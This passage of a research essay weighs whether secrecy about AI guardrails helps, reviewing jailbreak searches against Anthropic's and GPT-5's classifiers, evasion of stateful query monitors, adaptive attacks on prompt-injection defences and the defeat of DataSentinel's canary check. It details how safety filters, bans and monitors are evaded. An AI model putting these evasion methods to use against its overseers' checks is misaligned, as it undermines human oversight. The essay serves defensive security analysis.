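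The prompt may reveal which subjects the developer has ruled out and what exceptions it allows, but it doesn't contain the weights or thresholds of a separate classifier. A classifier may have its own prompt, as the Gemma 2 filters did, but if it returns only a verdict, an attacker has to infer its instructions from what it blocks. He may not need to know them, because the transferred attack was developed on filters with a much simpler prompt than the target's and still worked on a third of the questions.

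A developer should therefore assume that users will eventually read its system prompt, and leave out anything that would weaken the other safeguards if disclosed.

### What an attacker can do with one bit

UK AISI's attack used only one bit of information from each query, whether the system had flagged the exchange. It didn't use a similar model, a copied guardrail or a stolen prompt. In November 2025, Davies and colleagues ran it against two sets of filters for biological misuse: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5's input classifier. The search against Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries and cost $330, and the search against GPT-5's took 800,000 queries and cost $210.

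They scored each answer by how many specific technical details it contained, using questions that hadn't been used to develop the attack. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%.

| System | Average score with the attack | Best score in 50 queries per question |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, with simple follow-up prompting | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% |

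The averages in the middle column leave out attempts that returned nothing, so an attacker's typical attempt would go worse than they suggest. But he can keep trying, so the right-hand column is a better guide to what he would end up with.

The researchers worked from accounts that were exempt from bans, and they also used a jailbreak that a person had already found to get past the main model's own refusals. The results therefore show that a persistent search can defeat these filters without knowledge of their design, but not that a stranger with $330 could have defeated the whole system, even if he had known the method.

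It may seem surprising that one bit is enough. In fact, one bit is the most that a yes-or-no verdict can provide, and most verdicts provide much less. If a filter flags a query with probability p, the average information in its verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Each verdict from the filter gives the attacker one bit of information on average if half of his queries get through. If only one in 10,000 gets through, the average falls to about 0.0015 bits, because he could have predicted nearly every verdict. Random guessing against a good filter is therefore slow. UK AISI's method speeds up the search by favouring queries whose outcome is in doubt. On a simple test filter, it was about five times as fast as a version without this step, while purely random attempts never succeeded.

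Davies and colleagues say that the attack exploits fundamental properties of classifiers and that nobody can simply patch it. Anthropic reproduced the attack and reported preliminary findings on what might slow it down. Classifiers that read the model's internal activity may resist it better than those that read text, training a classifier on the attack's successful strings may help it catch new ones, and choosing at random between two similar classifiers may also help. Davies and colleagues still doubt that any defence that judges one exchange at a time can stop the attack completely. They recommend batch-level monitoring, which looks for attacks in patterns across many requests or accounts.

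### Looking for attacks across many queries

Researchers had already tried this on image classifiers, where an attacker looks for an adversarial example, an image with small changes that make the classifier mislabel it. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier usually has to send it thousands of slightly different versions of the same picture. Chen and colleagues proposed detecting these sequences of similar queries instead of the finished image. This approach is called stateful detection because the system keeps a record of earlier queries.

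One detection system stores each account's recent images and compares every new image with the 50 stored images most similar to it. If the new image is too similar to those 50 on average, the system reports an attack and the provider can close the account. An attacker then needs one account for each detection.

They first tested two standard attacks without changes. One took about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 detections, and the other took about 325,000 queries and triggered 6,377. Both rates are about one detection per 51 queries, close to the maximum for a system that needs 50 earlier images to detect an attack. Both attacks still succeeded every time, so the defence did not make the classifier harder to fool, but an attacker would have used up hundreds or thousands of accounts.

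Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own system by disguising the similarity between queries. In their tests of one attack, even the disguised versions set off at least a hundred detections on average.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found the defence much weaker. They got past it with fewer than 25 accounts, and the fastest attacks needed only two or three because they used far fewer queries. Designers of later defences had already worried that attackers could easily open more accounts, so some pooled the queries from all accounts and rejected any query too similar to an earlier one. One such defence, Blacklight, had stopped every standard attack.

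Feng and colleagues defeated these systems as well. An attacker could infer from each rejection that his query was too similar to an earlier one. He could then learn how different his queries had to be and keep them just far enough apart, without knowing which defence the provider was using. Against each of the four defences tested, the success rates of the best attacks rose from low levels, often 0%, to almost 100%. The extra queries cost between $1 and $18. When the researchers reconfigured a defence to be stricter, the attacks adapted and mostly kept working.

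A stricter similarity rule catches more attacks but also flags more honest users, because they send similar queries too. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these systems can detect at a given false-positive rate. Even at the 0.1% rate that Chen and colleagues chose, someone who sent 1,000 unrelated images would have about a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent. A provider that closed accounts at the first alarm would therefore soon lose many of its best customers.

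These results apply only partly to chatbots. An image classifier does not distinguish forbidden requests from allowed ones, so its monitor can only check how similar requests are to each other. A chatbot's monitor can also count how often the safety filter has flagged each account. An attacker can disguise the similarity between his requests, but avoiding flags is harder because he learns from having requests blocked.

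### What hiding scores is worth

These image studies also show roughly how much hiding a classifier's scores can slow an attack. The slower attack that Chen and colleagues tested used only the label the classifier chose, and it needed about 325,000 queries. Feng and colleagues ran a version of the same attack that used the classifier's probabilities, against the same defence, and it needed 861. Hiding the scores seems to have increased the number of queries needed by a factor of several hundred.

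But Feng and colleagues also ran a newer attack that used only labels and needed 1,063 queries, hardly more than the one that used probabilities. The comparison is loose, because the attacks measure changes to an image differently and the studies used different classifiers. Still, it suggests that hiding scores can greatly hinder one generation of attacks but barely affect the next.

Something similar has happened with language models. Davies and colleagues explain that earlier automated attacks relied on scores or other detailed feedback that Anthropic's system didn't provide. Hiding this information probably protected the classifiers until someone invented an attack that didn't need it. Hiding scores is still worthwhile because it takes the provider almost no effort and makes attacks harder, but it can't be the provider's main reason for confidence.

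A provider can't hide the last bit in the same way, because a user can usually see whether he got what he asked for. Uniform refusals would hide which stage had blocked him, but they probably wouldn't have prevented UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's filters, because that attack treated any refusal as a failure. The provider can still limit how many bits an attacker collects and make each one harder to get.

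### What a search would cost in accounts

Account closures could raise the cost of UK AISI's attack. Suppose that the filter flags half of the 660,000 queries and the provider closes an account after 100 flags. Each account would last for 200 queries, so the attack would use up 3,300 accounts. At $1 each, the accounts would cost $3,300, ten times as much as the queries. At $20 each, they would cost $66,000.

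The rule would rarely affect honest users. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's production system, a typical user would have to send about 200,000 requests to collect 100 flags, even if every flag were a mistake.

The attacker could respond by sending safer queries so that the filter flags fewer of them, but he could then predict most of the verdicts and would learn less from each. The formula for H(p) gives a rough idea of this tradeoff. The table assumes that he needs the same total amount of information however he searches, and that he uses it perfectly.

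| Share of queries flagged | Queries needed | Cost of queries | Accounts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 660,000 | $330 | 3,300 |
| 10% | 1.4 million | $700 | 1,400 |
| 1% | 8.2 million | $4,100 | 820 |

The quietest search uses up a quarter as many accounts as the loudest one, but it takes more than twelve times as many queries, so rate limits would slow it down much more. If each account can send 1,000 requests a day and the attacker runs 20 accounts at a time, the loudest search takes 33 days and the quietest takes more than a year. Bans are therefore most useful against loud searches and rate limits against quiet ones, and a provider that uses both makes it hard for the attacker to search quickly without using up many accounts.

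This protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. Chen and colleagues assume that each account requires something an attacker must obtain, such as a valid credit card or phone number, while Feng and colleagues think an attacker can create false accounts for almost no money. If Feng and colleagues are right about a particular service, 3,300 closures would be only a nuisance to the attacker, and the provider would have to recognise that many accounts belong to the same person, perhaps from their payment details or similar queries.

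### How secrecy and monitoring depend on each other

Hiding a classifier's design doesn't protect it for long without monitoring. UK AISI's researchers knew none of the details that Anthropic had kept secret, but nobody closed their accounts, so they could keep sending queries until they no longer needed those details. A hidden design forces attackers to search by trial and error, which is a serious obstacle only if someone is tracking their attempts.

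Monitoring also works much less well without secrecy. If an attacker has the filter's weights, or a good enough copy, he can do the whole search on his own computer and contact the provider only when he has an attack that works. The transferred attack in McKenzie and colleagues' study needed 40 queries per question. Under the rule in the example, the provider wouldn't close any accounts over one question, even if it flagged all 40 queries. Chen and colleagues say that their system can't detect an attack prepared entirely offline.

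The developer would also lose information if an attacker could search for jailbreaks on his own copy of the classifier, because the developer might learn of a jailbreak only after someone had used it. When the attacker has to search through the developer's service, the developer can record every attempt, including the successful ones, and train the classifier on them. Keeping this information is a stronger reason to keep the weights private than the hope that nobody will ever work out how the classifier behaves.

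The monitoring rule also needs to be kept partly secret. An attacker who knows that the limit is 100 flags can abandon each account after 99. If he also knows that flags expire after a month, he can reuse the accounts once they do. The rejections in Feng and colleagues' experiments revealed the rule because they came immediately, on the query that broke it.

Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the ban. The delay also lets the attacker make more queries from each account. In the example, an account lasts for 200 queries without a delay. If the provider waits for another 500 on average, each account lasts for about 700, and the search takes about 940 accounts instead of 3,300. A short delay may hide the trigger well enough, particularly if the rule depends on more than a simple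 count.

Secrecy and monitoring together mainly make a jailbreak harder to find, and they do much less once somebody has found one. The text that UK AISI's attack produced worked on questions it hadn't been developed for, so many people could use the result of one successful search, and each might send only a few requests from an account that had never been flagged. The developer then has to rely on the classifier itself, or change it before the attack spreads.

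## How much inside knowledge helps an attacker

A developer that hides a safeguard's design assumes that attackers would do better if they knew it. A direct test would give the design to one of two equally skilled groups of attackers, then compare how often each group succeeds and how much work it takes. Hardly anyone has published such a test. The closest is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), where an automated search beat a defence called MELON 76% of the time when given no information about it and 95% of the time when given its full design.

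Other studies gave every attacker the same information or changed several things at once, so they are better evidence of what attackers can do without knowing the design than of how much knowing it would help.

### Attacks on twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had stopped almost every attack in their designers' own tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The four types of attack differed in what the attacker knew and saw.

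| Attack | What the attacker knew | What the attacker saw after each try |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: calculates which words to change | The model's internal parameters | How close the model was to giving the harmful answer |
| Reinforcement learning: trains a model to write attacks | The methods section of the paper on the defence | The system's replies, and a score based partly on the model's word probabilities |
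| Search: a model keeps rewriting the most promising attacks | Mainly the goal and what feedback to expect, plus the full design in one MELON test | The system's replies, and a filter's verdict and confidence score where there was a filter |
| People: over 500 entrants in a contest with $20,000 in prizes | Nothing, not even that a defence might be present | The AI agent's reasoning and actions, and whether the attack had worked |

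RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt to the user's request, was the only defence to face both of the first two attacks. The gradient attack, with full access to the model, succeeded on 96% of harmful requests. The reinforcement-learning attack, which used information from the paper but had no access to the model's internals, succeeded on 98%. So the extra access didn't help here, although Nasr and colleagues regard gradient attacks on language models as unreliable, and a better method might have benefited more from it.

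It is also hard to detect any benefit from extra knowledge when attackers already succeed 98% of the time. This problem affects much of the study. The search succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences that rearrange or mark the prompt, so more information about them could have raised its success rate by a few points at most. That information might have saved the attacker some effort, but Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could withstand a determined attacker at all, not measuring effort. They followed Kerckhoffs in assuming that such an attacker knows the design.

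### A filter with a secret design

One of the 12 defences, Google's Model Armor, is a commercial filter whose design is secret. Nasr and colleagues tested it and three filters whose designs are public on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an attacker plants an instruction to divert an AI agent. They ran the search with four models as the agent and allowed up to 800 queries per task. The middle column below averages their results for the four models. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each filter in place.

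| Filter | Design | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 93% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | Public | 91% | 72% |
| Protect AI | Public | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Secret | 78% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Public | 61% | 39% |

Model Armor did better than two of the public filters and worse than the third, PIGuard. This isn't a fair test of secrecy, because the search used the verdicts and scores of all four filters but not the published parameters of the open ones, so their openness gave the attacker no advantage. The differences probably come from how good the filters are and how much they block. PIGuard may have done best partly because it is strict, since it stopped the agent from doing nearly half of its ordinary work, but Protect AI's filter blocked as much of that work and stopped far fewer attacks.

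The Model Armor result shows that an attacker can do well against a filter without knowing how it works. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded on 90% of tasks, and the median successful search took 22 queries, compared with 13 without a filter. But the attacker could see Model Armor's confidence scores, and Google's secrecy about the filter's design might have helped more if Google had also hidden those scores.

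### What a crowd can do without the design

The contest is better evidence about uninformed attackers, because the organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell entrants that some of the agents had defences. People and the automated search both attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

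People may have outperformed the search because they had more attempts, even though only the search could see the filters' scores. The search had one run at each combination, while up to about 500 people could try. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it.

A crowd of attackers can make up for a lack of knowledge by trying many different things. If each uninformed attacker has a 5% chance of breaking a safeguard and a hundred try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. If knowing the design doubled each attacker's chance to 10%, it would help a lone attacker a great deal but hardly change the crowd's chance of success. Hiding a popular chatbot's design may therefore do little to prevent the first successful attack, even if it makes most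 individual attackers fail.

The contestants also had help that a real attacker would often lack. They could watch the agent reason and act, and they could see at once on the contest website whether they had succeeded. The contest shows that people with good feedback can succeed without knowing the design, but it doesn't show how well they would do if they lacked the feedback too.

### A public test with a published method

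In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, and entrants could read a good deal about the design in the accompanying paper. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers generated training data for the input and output classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and it includes the classifiers' prompt templates, though the researchers withheld some details to protect the system.

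Entrants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's report on the test, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It considered another person's jailbreak borderline, because that person had to feed the model parts of one answer and rework the attack for several questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

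The successful methods included ciphers that hid answers from the output classifier and harmless words that stood in for the names of chemicals. Someone who had read the paper would have known about the output classifier. But ciphers were already common, so their use doesn't show that anyone needed the paper.

An earlier, invitation-only test might seem to provide the missing comparison. Before the paper came out, 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype, for prizes of up to $15,000, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. It would be easy to conclude that publishing the method made the difference, but the numbers are too small for that. Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at random, at the public test's rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would then be

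e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 0.28.

So the private test would have found nothing more than a quarter of the time even if the paper had made no difference. The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than the later system, and its attackers had to answer ten questions instead of eight.

The entrants in the public test had other advantages too, any of which could have mattered more than the paper. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it says that in normal use it would watch for people who kept setting them off and might then update them.

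The private test also shows a limit to what an attacker can learn from a published design. One entrant's apparent universal jailbreak was actually a programming error that made the system keep sending up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Nobody could have learned this from the design, because the system wasn't following it.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal of the private test, because an attack that got answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Counting only universal jailbreaks can also understate how much inside knowledge helps, since the test would not detect an improvement from two answered questions to four.

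### Tests by government institutes

Government testers are well placed to learn how much inside knowledge helps an attacker, because developers can share confidential information with them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes CAISI's task as working with American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks.

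In July 2025, CAISI helped OpenAI look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer. CyberScoop reports that the work uncovered two new vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to bypass its protections and remotely control computer systems through the agent.

UK AISI also worked with both companies that year. Davies says his team tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 with OpenAI. The accounts they used for Boundary Point Jailbreaking were exempt from bans, but this privilege gave them no knowledge of the safeguards' design.

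These projects show that expert outsiders can find serious flaws when a developer cooperates, but they don't show how much of that success depended on what the developer told them. OpenAI says its work with CAISI aims to find and fix vulnerabilities. That doesn't require a second team working without the developer's help, but without such a team there is nothing to compare the results with.

Testers with official backing don't always succeed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. The company wrote this while contesting an order that had forced it to withdraw the model, so it had a strong interest in making the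 safeguards look good.

### Whether secrecy explains the gap between developers

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, Timm and colleagues sent the same 1,500 attacks to the leading models of four companies. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, estimates that finding one for either model would cost more than $14,000, compared with about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

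The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, not a price at which anyone succeeded. It depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, so more failed attacks would have raised it. The scoring also made it hard for an attack to count as universal, which required a score of 75%. On a hand-checked sample, the automatic graders missed 23.6% of successful answers. If they missed the same share everywhere, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The same rule applied to all four models, so it can't explain the gap, but some attacks may have come close even where no universal one was found.

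Anthropic, one of the two companies that did well, has disclosed a great deal about its safeguards. It has published two papers on its classifiers, including how the later system combines its scores. It has also published its models' system prompts and a detailed list of the cyber activities that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. OpenAI, the other company that did well, published an account of the layered safeguards on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Secrecy could explain why these two companies did better than Google and xAI only if Google and xAI had disclosed even more than Anthropic.

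FAR.AI's attacks wouldn't have used such disclosures anyway. The researchers built the attacks from 67 techniques, most of which they adapted from papers, code and online forums, and didn't adjust any attack after it failed. They weren't trying to work out the safeguards' design, so hiding it couldn't have confused them.

Secrecy could still have had an indirect effect. People who post jailbreaks on forums learn by trial and error, and they may have developed fewer tricks for systems that gave them less feedback. FAR.AI's techniques would then be less suited to those systems. The leaderboard can't rule this out, but several other explanations have more evidence.

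Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on several safeguards that back each other up. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its layered system in July. FAR.AI says that the defences weaker developers need to catch up are public and already in use at other companies. If so, those developers could have copied them, and the stronger ones did well despite having disclosed roughly what they were doing.

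According to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI had already found critical flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and helped OpenAI and Anthropic address them. The two companies may therefore have fixed the kinds of weakness that FAR.AI tends to look for. That would be a benefit of letting outsiders test the safeguards, which is nearly the opposite of secrecy.

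The leaderboard counts successful attacks but not harmless requests that a model refuses. A company can therefore improve its position by making its classifier stricter, even if the classifier gets no better at telling attacks from harmless requests. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5's cyber classifiers a wider safety margin than those of earlier models, so they block more harmless requests.

In Davies's comparison of models, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Differences in FAR.AI's settings don't explain the gap between models either. FAR.AI first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that resisted the attacks, at a medium level of reasoning and ran Grok and Gemini at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so these settings should have made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol easier to attack.

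Other tests of Fable 5 are consistent with the idea that a safeguard can do well after its developer has published much of the method. SC Media, citing the company's report on the model, says a public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. The attempts produced no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks worked on particular, simpler tasks. However, even if universal jailbreaks turned up as often as in the 2025 public test, a programme of that length would find none about three times out of four.

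The leaderboard contains one useful comparison of what attackers knew, though not of inside knowledge. FAR.AI's software put together 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500.

| Model | Random attacks that were universal | Expert's attacks that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (2%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
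| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

The red-teamer's attacks were about 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. The red-teamer knew what tends to work on language models in general and hadn't tailored the attacks to any one of them. Against a weak safeguard, this experience may help an attacker more than knowing the design would, and a developer can't keep such experience secret. It made no measurable difference against the two strongest systems, where an attacker might have most to gain from inside knowledge. Nobody has published a test of how much inside knowledge would help against those systems.

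### What a controlled experiment would look like

A good experiment would separate knowledge of the design from feedback, because both have varied between the existing studies. The simplest version has four groups:

| | Sees only whether the request was blocked | Also sees the classifier's scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Not told the design** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Told the design** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

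The organisers would assign attackers to the groups at random and give everyone the same frozen system, questions, time, pay and rules about account closures. The difference between groups 1 and 3 would show how much knowing the design helps an attacker who gets little feedback, and the difference between groups 2 and 4 would show how much it helps one who gets a lot. If attackers can learn from the scores most of what they would learn from the design, the second difference should be smaller.

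The organisers would also need to define "the design" precisely. A diagram of the stages might help an attacker much less than the training data would, and the classifier's weights would give a different kind of advantage by letting the attacker practise in private. With enough attackers, the organisers could test the effect of each separately.

The number of people the experiment needs depends largely on what it measures. One of the 339 entrants in Anthropic's public test found a clearly universal jailbreak. If knowing the design doubled an attacker's chance from 1 in 339 to 2 in 339, the organisers would need about 8,000 informed and 8,000 uninformed attackers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With an easier target that 30% of uninformed attackers and 60% of informed ones could reach, they would need about 42 in each group.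 They could also count the questions each person answered and record how long each success took. Time matters because both groups might eventually succeed, and secrecy's main benefit could be delay.

Testing the same people before and after showing them the design would require fewer participants, but they would also improve with practice, so some of them would have to continue without seeing the design for comparison.

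Automated attackers avoid this problem because researchers can restart them with no memory of earlier attempts. That made the MELON comparison easy to run, and researchers could repeat it with ordinary classifiers. They would need to use an unpublished design, because the attacking model might have learned about a published one in training. They also couldn't assume that inside knowledge helps people and models equally, since either may notice a weakness in a design document that the other misses.

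Developers already have most of what they would need to measure how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give their human red-teamers the details of any defences in the system. A company that follows this advice could withhold the details from a randomly chosen half of the team for the first week. Comparing the two halves' results would show roughly how much secrecy protects the system, though the company would lose a little testing time.

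## Small replaceable secrets: random delimiters, canaries and hidden checks

Unlike guardrail classifiers, some defences against prompt injection have a part that works somewhat like a cryptographic key. Their designers publish the whole method and hide only a short value, which is easy to replace. Hiding the value helps only if an attacker needs it to succeed.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the text it should process as one string. A developer can put delimiters, such as brackets, around the text to be processed and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. But an attacker who knows the delimiters can include a closing bracket in that text, and the model may treat whatever follows as a genuine instruction.

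### A different boundary for each request

In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) propose making the delimiters unpredictable. Their method, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA), uses a list of separators, each a pair of markers for the start and end of the outside text. For every request, the software picks a pair at random, puts the text between the two markers and tells the model which markers to look for. This takes 0.06 milliseconds and requires no retraining.

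Suppose that the attacker knows all n separators on the list but not which one the software will draw. He guesses right with probability 1/n, and Wang and colleagues assume that a right guess always gets through. A wrong guess still gets through sometimes, with an average probability p. His chance of success is then

P = 1/n + (n − 1)/n × p.

The formula for an attacker who doesn't know the list omits the first term. Hiding the list therefore lowers the attacker's chance of success by exactly 1/n, or one percentage point with 100 separators.

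| | p = 5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separators | 5.95% | 1.99% |
| 1,000 separators | 5.10% | 1.10% |
| Unlimited separators | 5% | 1% |

Making the list ten times as long lowers the attacker's chance of success by less than one percentage point, while reducing p from 5% to 1% lowers it by about four. How well each separator works when the attacker guesses wrong therefore matters more than the length of the list.

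Wang and colleagues therefore searched for separators that models would treat as boundaries. They started with 100, kept the 20 that performed best against a set of strong attacks, and had a language model produce variations on them, which yielded 84 separators with an average p of at most 5%. Long markers with repeated symbols and plain labels such as "BEGIN" worked best. None of the emoji separators got p below 10%, perhaps because the model treated them as decoration. A separator has to be hard to guess and also look like a boundary to the model, so random separators aren't interchangeable in the way that random cryptographic keys normally are.

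The wording of the instructions mattered even more. In a test on GPT-3.5 that kept the list of separators the same, attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best of five wordings and 95% with the worst.

Wang and colleagues then tested the best wording and separators against 1,200 attacks of 12 known kinds, trying each attack five times. The attacks worked most often on Meta's Llama 3.3, at 8.17%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 4.28%. The rates for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were lower, at 1.92% and 1.83%. Because the attacks came from earlier research and weren't attempts to guess PPA's separators, these figures mostly measure p rather than the value of randomness. Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

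### Guessing, leaks and fresh separators

An attacker who knows a list of 100 separators has a 1% chance of guessing the right one. If he can make 100 independent tries, the chance that at least one guess is right is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The attacker may get those tries without extra work. If he plants his text on a web page and a hundred people's AI agents read it, he gets a hundred tries from one attack. The calculation also includes only one guess per try, though a long text has room for several.

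If the list is secret, the attacker can try to learn it from the model's replies, because a model sometimes repeats the markers it was given. PPA has 84 separators, so one leaked pair would match about one in 84 later requests, and each new pair leaked would improve the attacker's odds.

Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, deal with this by making new separators for every request, so a leaked separator is useless for the next one. The software runs the time, a session identifier and a fresh 128-bit random number through a standard scrambling function, and puts 24 hexadecimal digits (96 bits) of the result in each separator. Those digits allow about 8 × 10^28 possibilities. After a trillion guesses, an attacker's chance of having been right even once would be about one in 80 million billion.

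Dorzhiev and Liu tested this on Llama 3.3. One attack, which put fake markers in the text, got the model to reveal the real ones in 47% of attempts with the fixed list and in none with fresh separators. Another asked the model to repeat its markers and worked every time with both. Fresh separators limit the damage from a leak but don't prevent the leak. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest having software check each reply for anything that looks like a marker before sending it.

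Their main result is harder to interpret. An attack that combined odd spelling with urgent language succeeded 88% of the time against the fixed list of separators and 38% against fresh ones. But no separators leaked in either condition, and the attack used the same text every time. It could hardly have been exploiting separators from earlier requests, so the improvement must have another cause. The new separators are long and labeled "BEGIN" and "END", both features that Wang and colleagues had found effective, so the format may have helped more than changing the separators for each request. Testing one fixed separator in the new format would distinguish the two explanations. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same attack's success rate fell only from 45% to 38%, which could easily be chance.

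The follow-up also makes PPA look less secure than the original results did. Wang and colleagues had reported a success rate of only 1.6% on Llama 3.3 for attacks that split an instruction into pieces. Dorzhiev and Liu used a single attack of this kind on the same model, and it succeeded against the fixed list in 26 of 30 attempts. An attacker needs only one attack that nearly always works, and a low average over many attacks can hide it.

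### Persuasion inside the boundary

An unguessable separator stops an attacker from forging the end of the outside text, but not from writing something inside the boundary that the model obeys. In the formula for PPA, p represents this remaining risk, which persists however many separators there are. Even at GPT-3.5's attack success rate of 1.83%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once.

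Adaptive attackers can probably do much better than that. Nasr and colleagues beat Spotlighting, a defence that uses special delimiters to mark which text the model should trust, more than 95% of the time. People in their contest produced another 265 successful attacks on it. The successful attacks were of the same types as those that worked without the defence, which suggests that most attackers ignored the delimiters. One type presents the attacker's task as a step the agent has to complete before it can do what the user asked. Changing the delimiters for every request wouldn't make that claim less convincing.

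Forging a boundary may also be easier than the odds of guessing the delimiter imply, because a language model may accept something similar where an ordinary program would require an exact match. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made outside text look like trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender, using delimiters that a program would have rejected. Across six models, this worked 31% to 43% of the time on JSON, a common format for structured data, and 33% to 100% of the time on descriptions of web pages. Such models might also accept a delimiter with the wrong random digits, though presumably less often if their instructions gave the exact delimiter.

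Another approach tries to make the boundary hard to forge without keeping it secret. *LTBD* (2026) describes delimiters that a model learns as internal representations, so an attacker who types the same characters doesn't produce the same effect. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of attacks rose only from 0.00% to 0.48% when the attacker knew the delimiters and tried to forge them. This is encouraging, but the model had been trained on the same five forgery patterns used in the test, and an attacker could use a new one. The result also doesn't show that the model would resist attacks that rely on persuasion instead of forgery.

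### DataSentinel's hidden string

Some defences use the secret to test the outside text rather than to mark where it begins and ends. The secret is then a canary, a planted value whose appearance or disappearance reveals an attack. Before the main model sees a piece of outside text, *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives it to a second model, the detector, with an instruction to repeat a string of seven random characters and ignore the text that follows. The detector should repeat the string if the text is harmless, but if the text contains an instruction, the detector may follow that instead. A missing string is therefore a sign that something is wrong.

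This only works if the detector is easily distracted, so Liu and colleagues trained it to be more vulnerable to injections than a normal model. They alternated between searching for text that would evade the detector and retraining the detector to catch it. They assumed the attacker knew everything except the string, and compared this to the assumption cryptographers make about keys. A string of seven capital letters has 26^7 possibilities, or about 8 billion.

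In its own paper's tests, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. It also did well against attacks designed to evade it, except when the attacker's task was of the same type as the user's (both were to judge whether a text was positive or negative). It missed 87% of those attacks.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker doesn't have to guess the string. The detector can only repeat the string if it is in the prompt, and the attacker's text is in the same prompt. That text can therefore get the detector to produce the string without the attacker ever learning it, so a longer string wouldn't help. This worked on average 94% of the time in a test with 500 different strings.

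In full attacks, which also had to divert the main model, DataSentinel caught less than 13% of attempts for six of the seven attacker tasks, and as little as 1.5% for one of them. It caught about half for the seventh, the one used to train it. Making the detector easier to distract had backfired, because it also made the detector more likely to follow an instruction to output the secret string.

Liu and colleagues anticipated an attack much like this one. When they tested their own version, DataSentinel caught at least 94% of attempts on every task except judging whether a text is positive or negative. Choudhary and colleagues succeeded with a similar idea worded differently. They argue that more training wouldn't fix this, because there are practically endless ways to phrase such an instruction.

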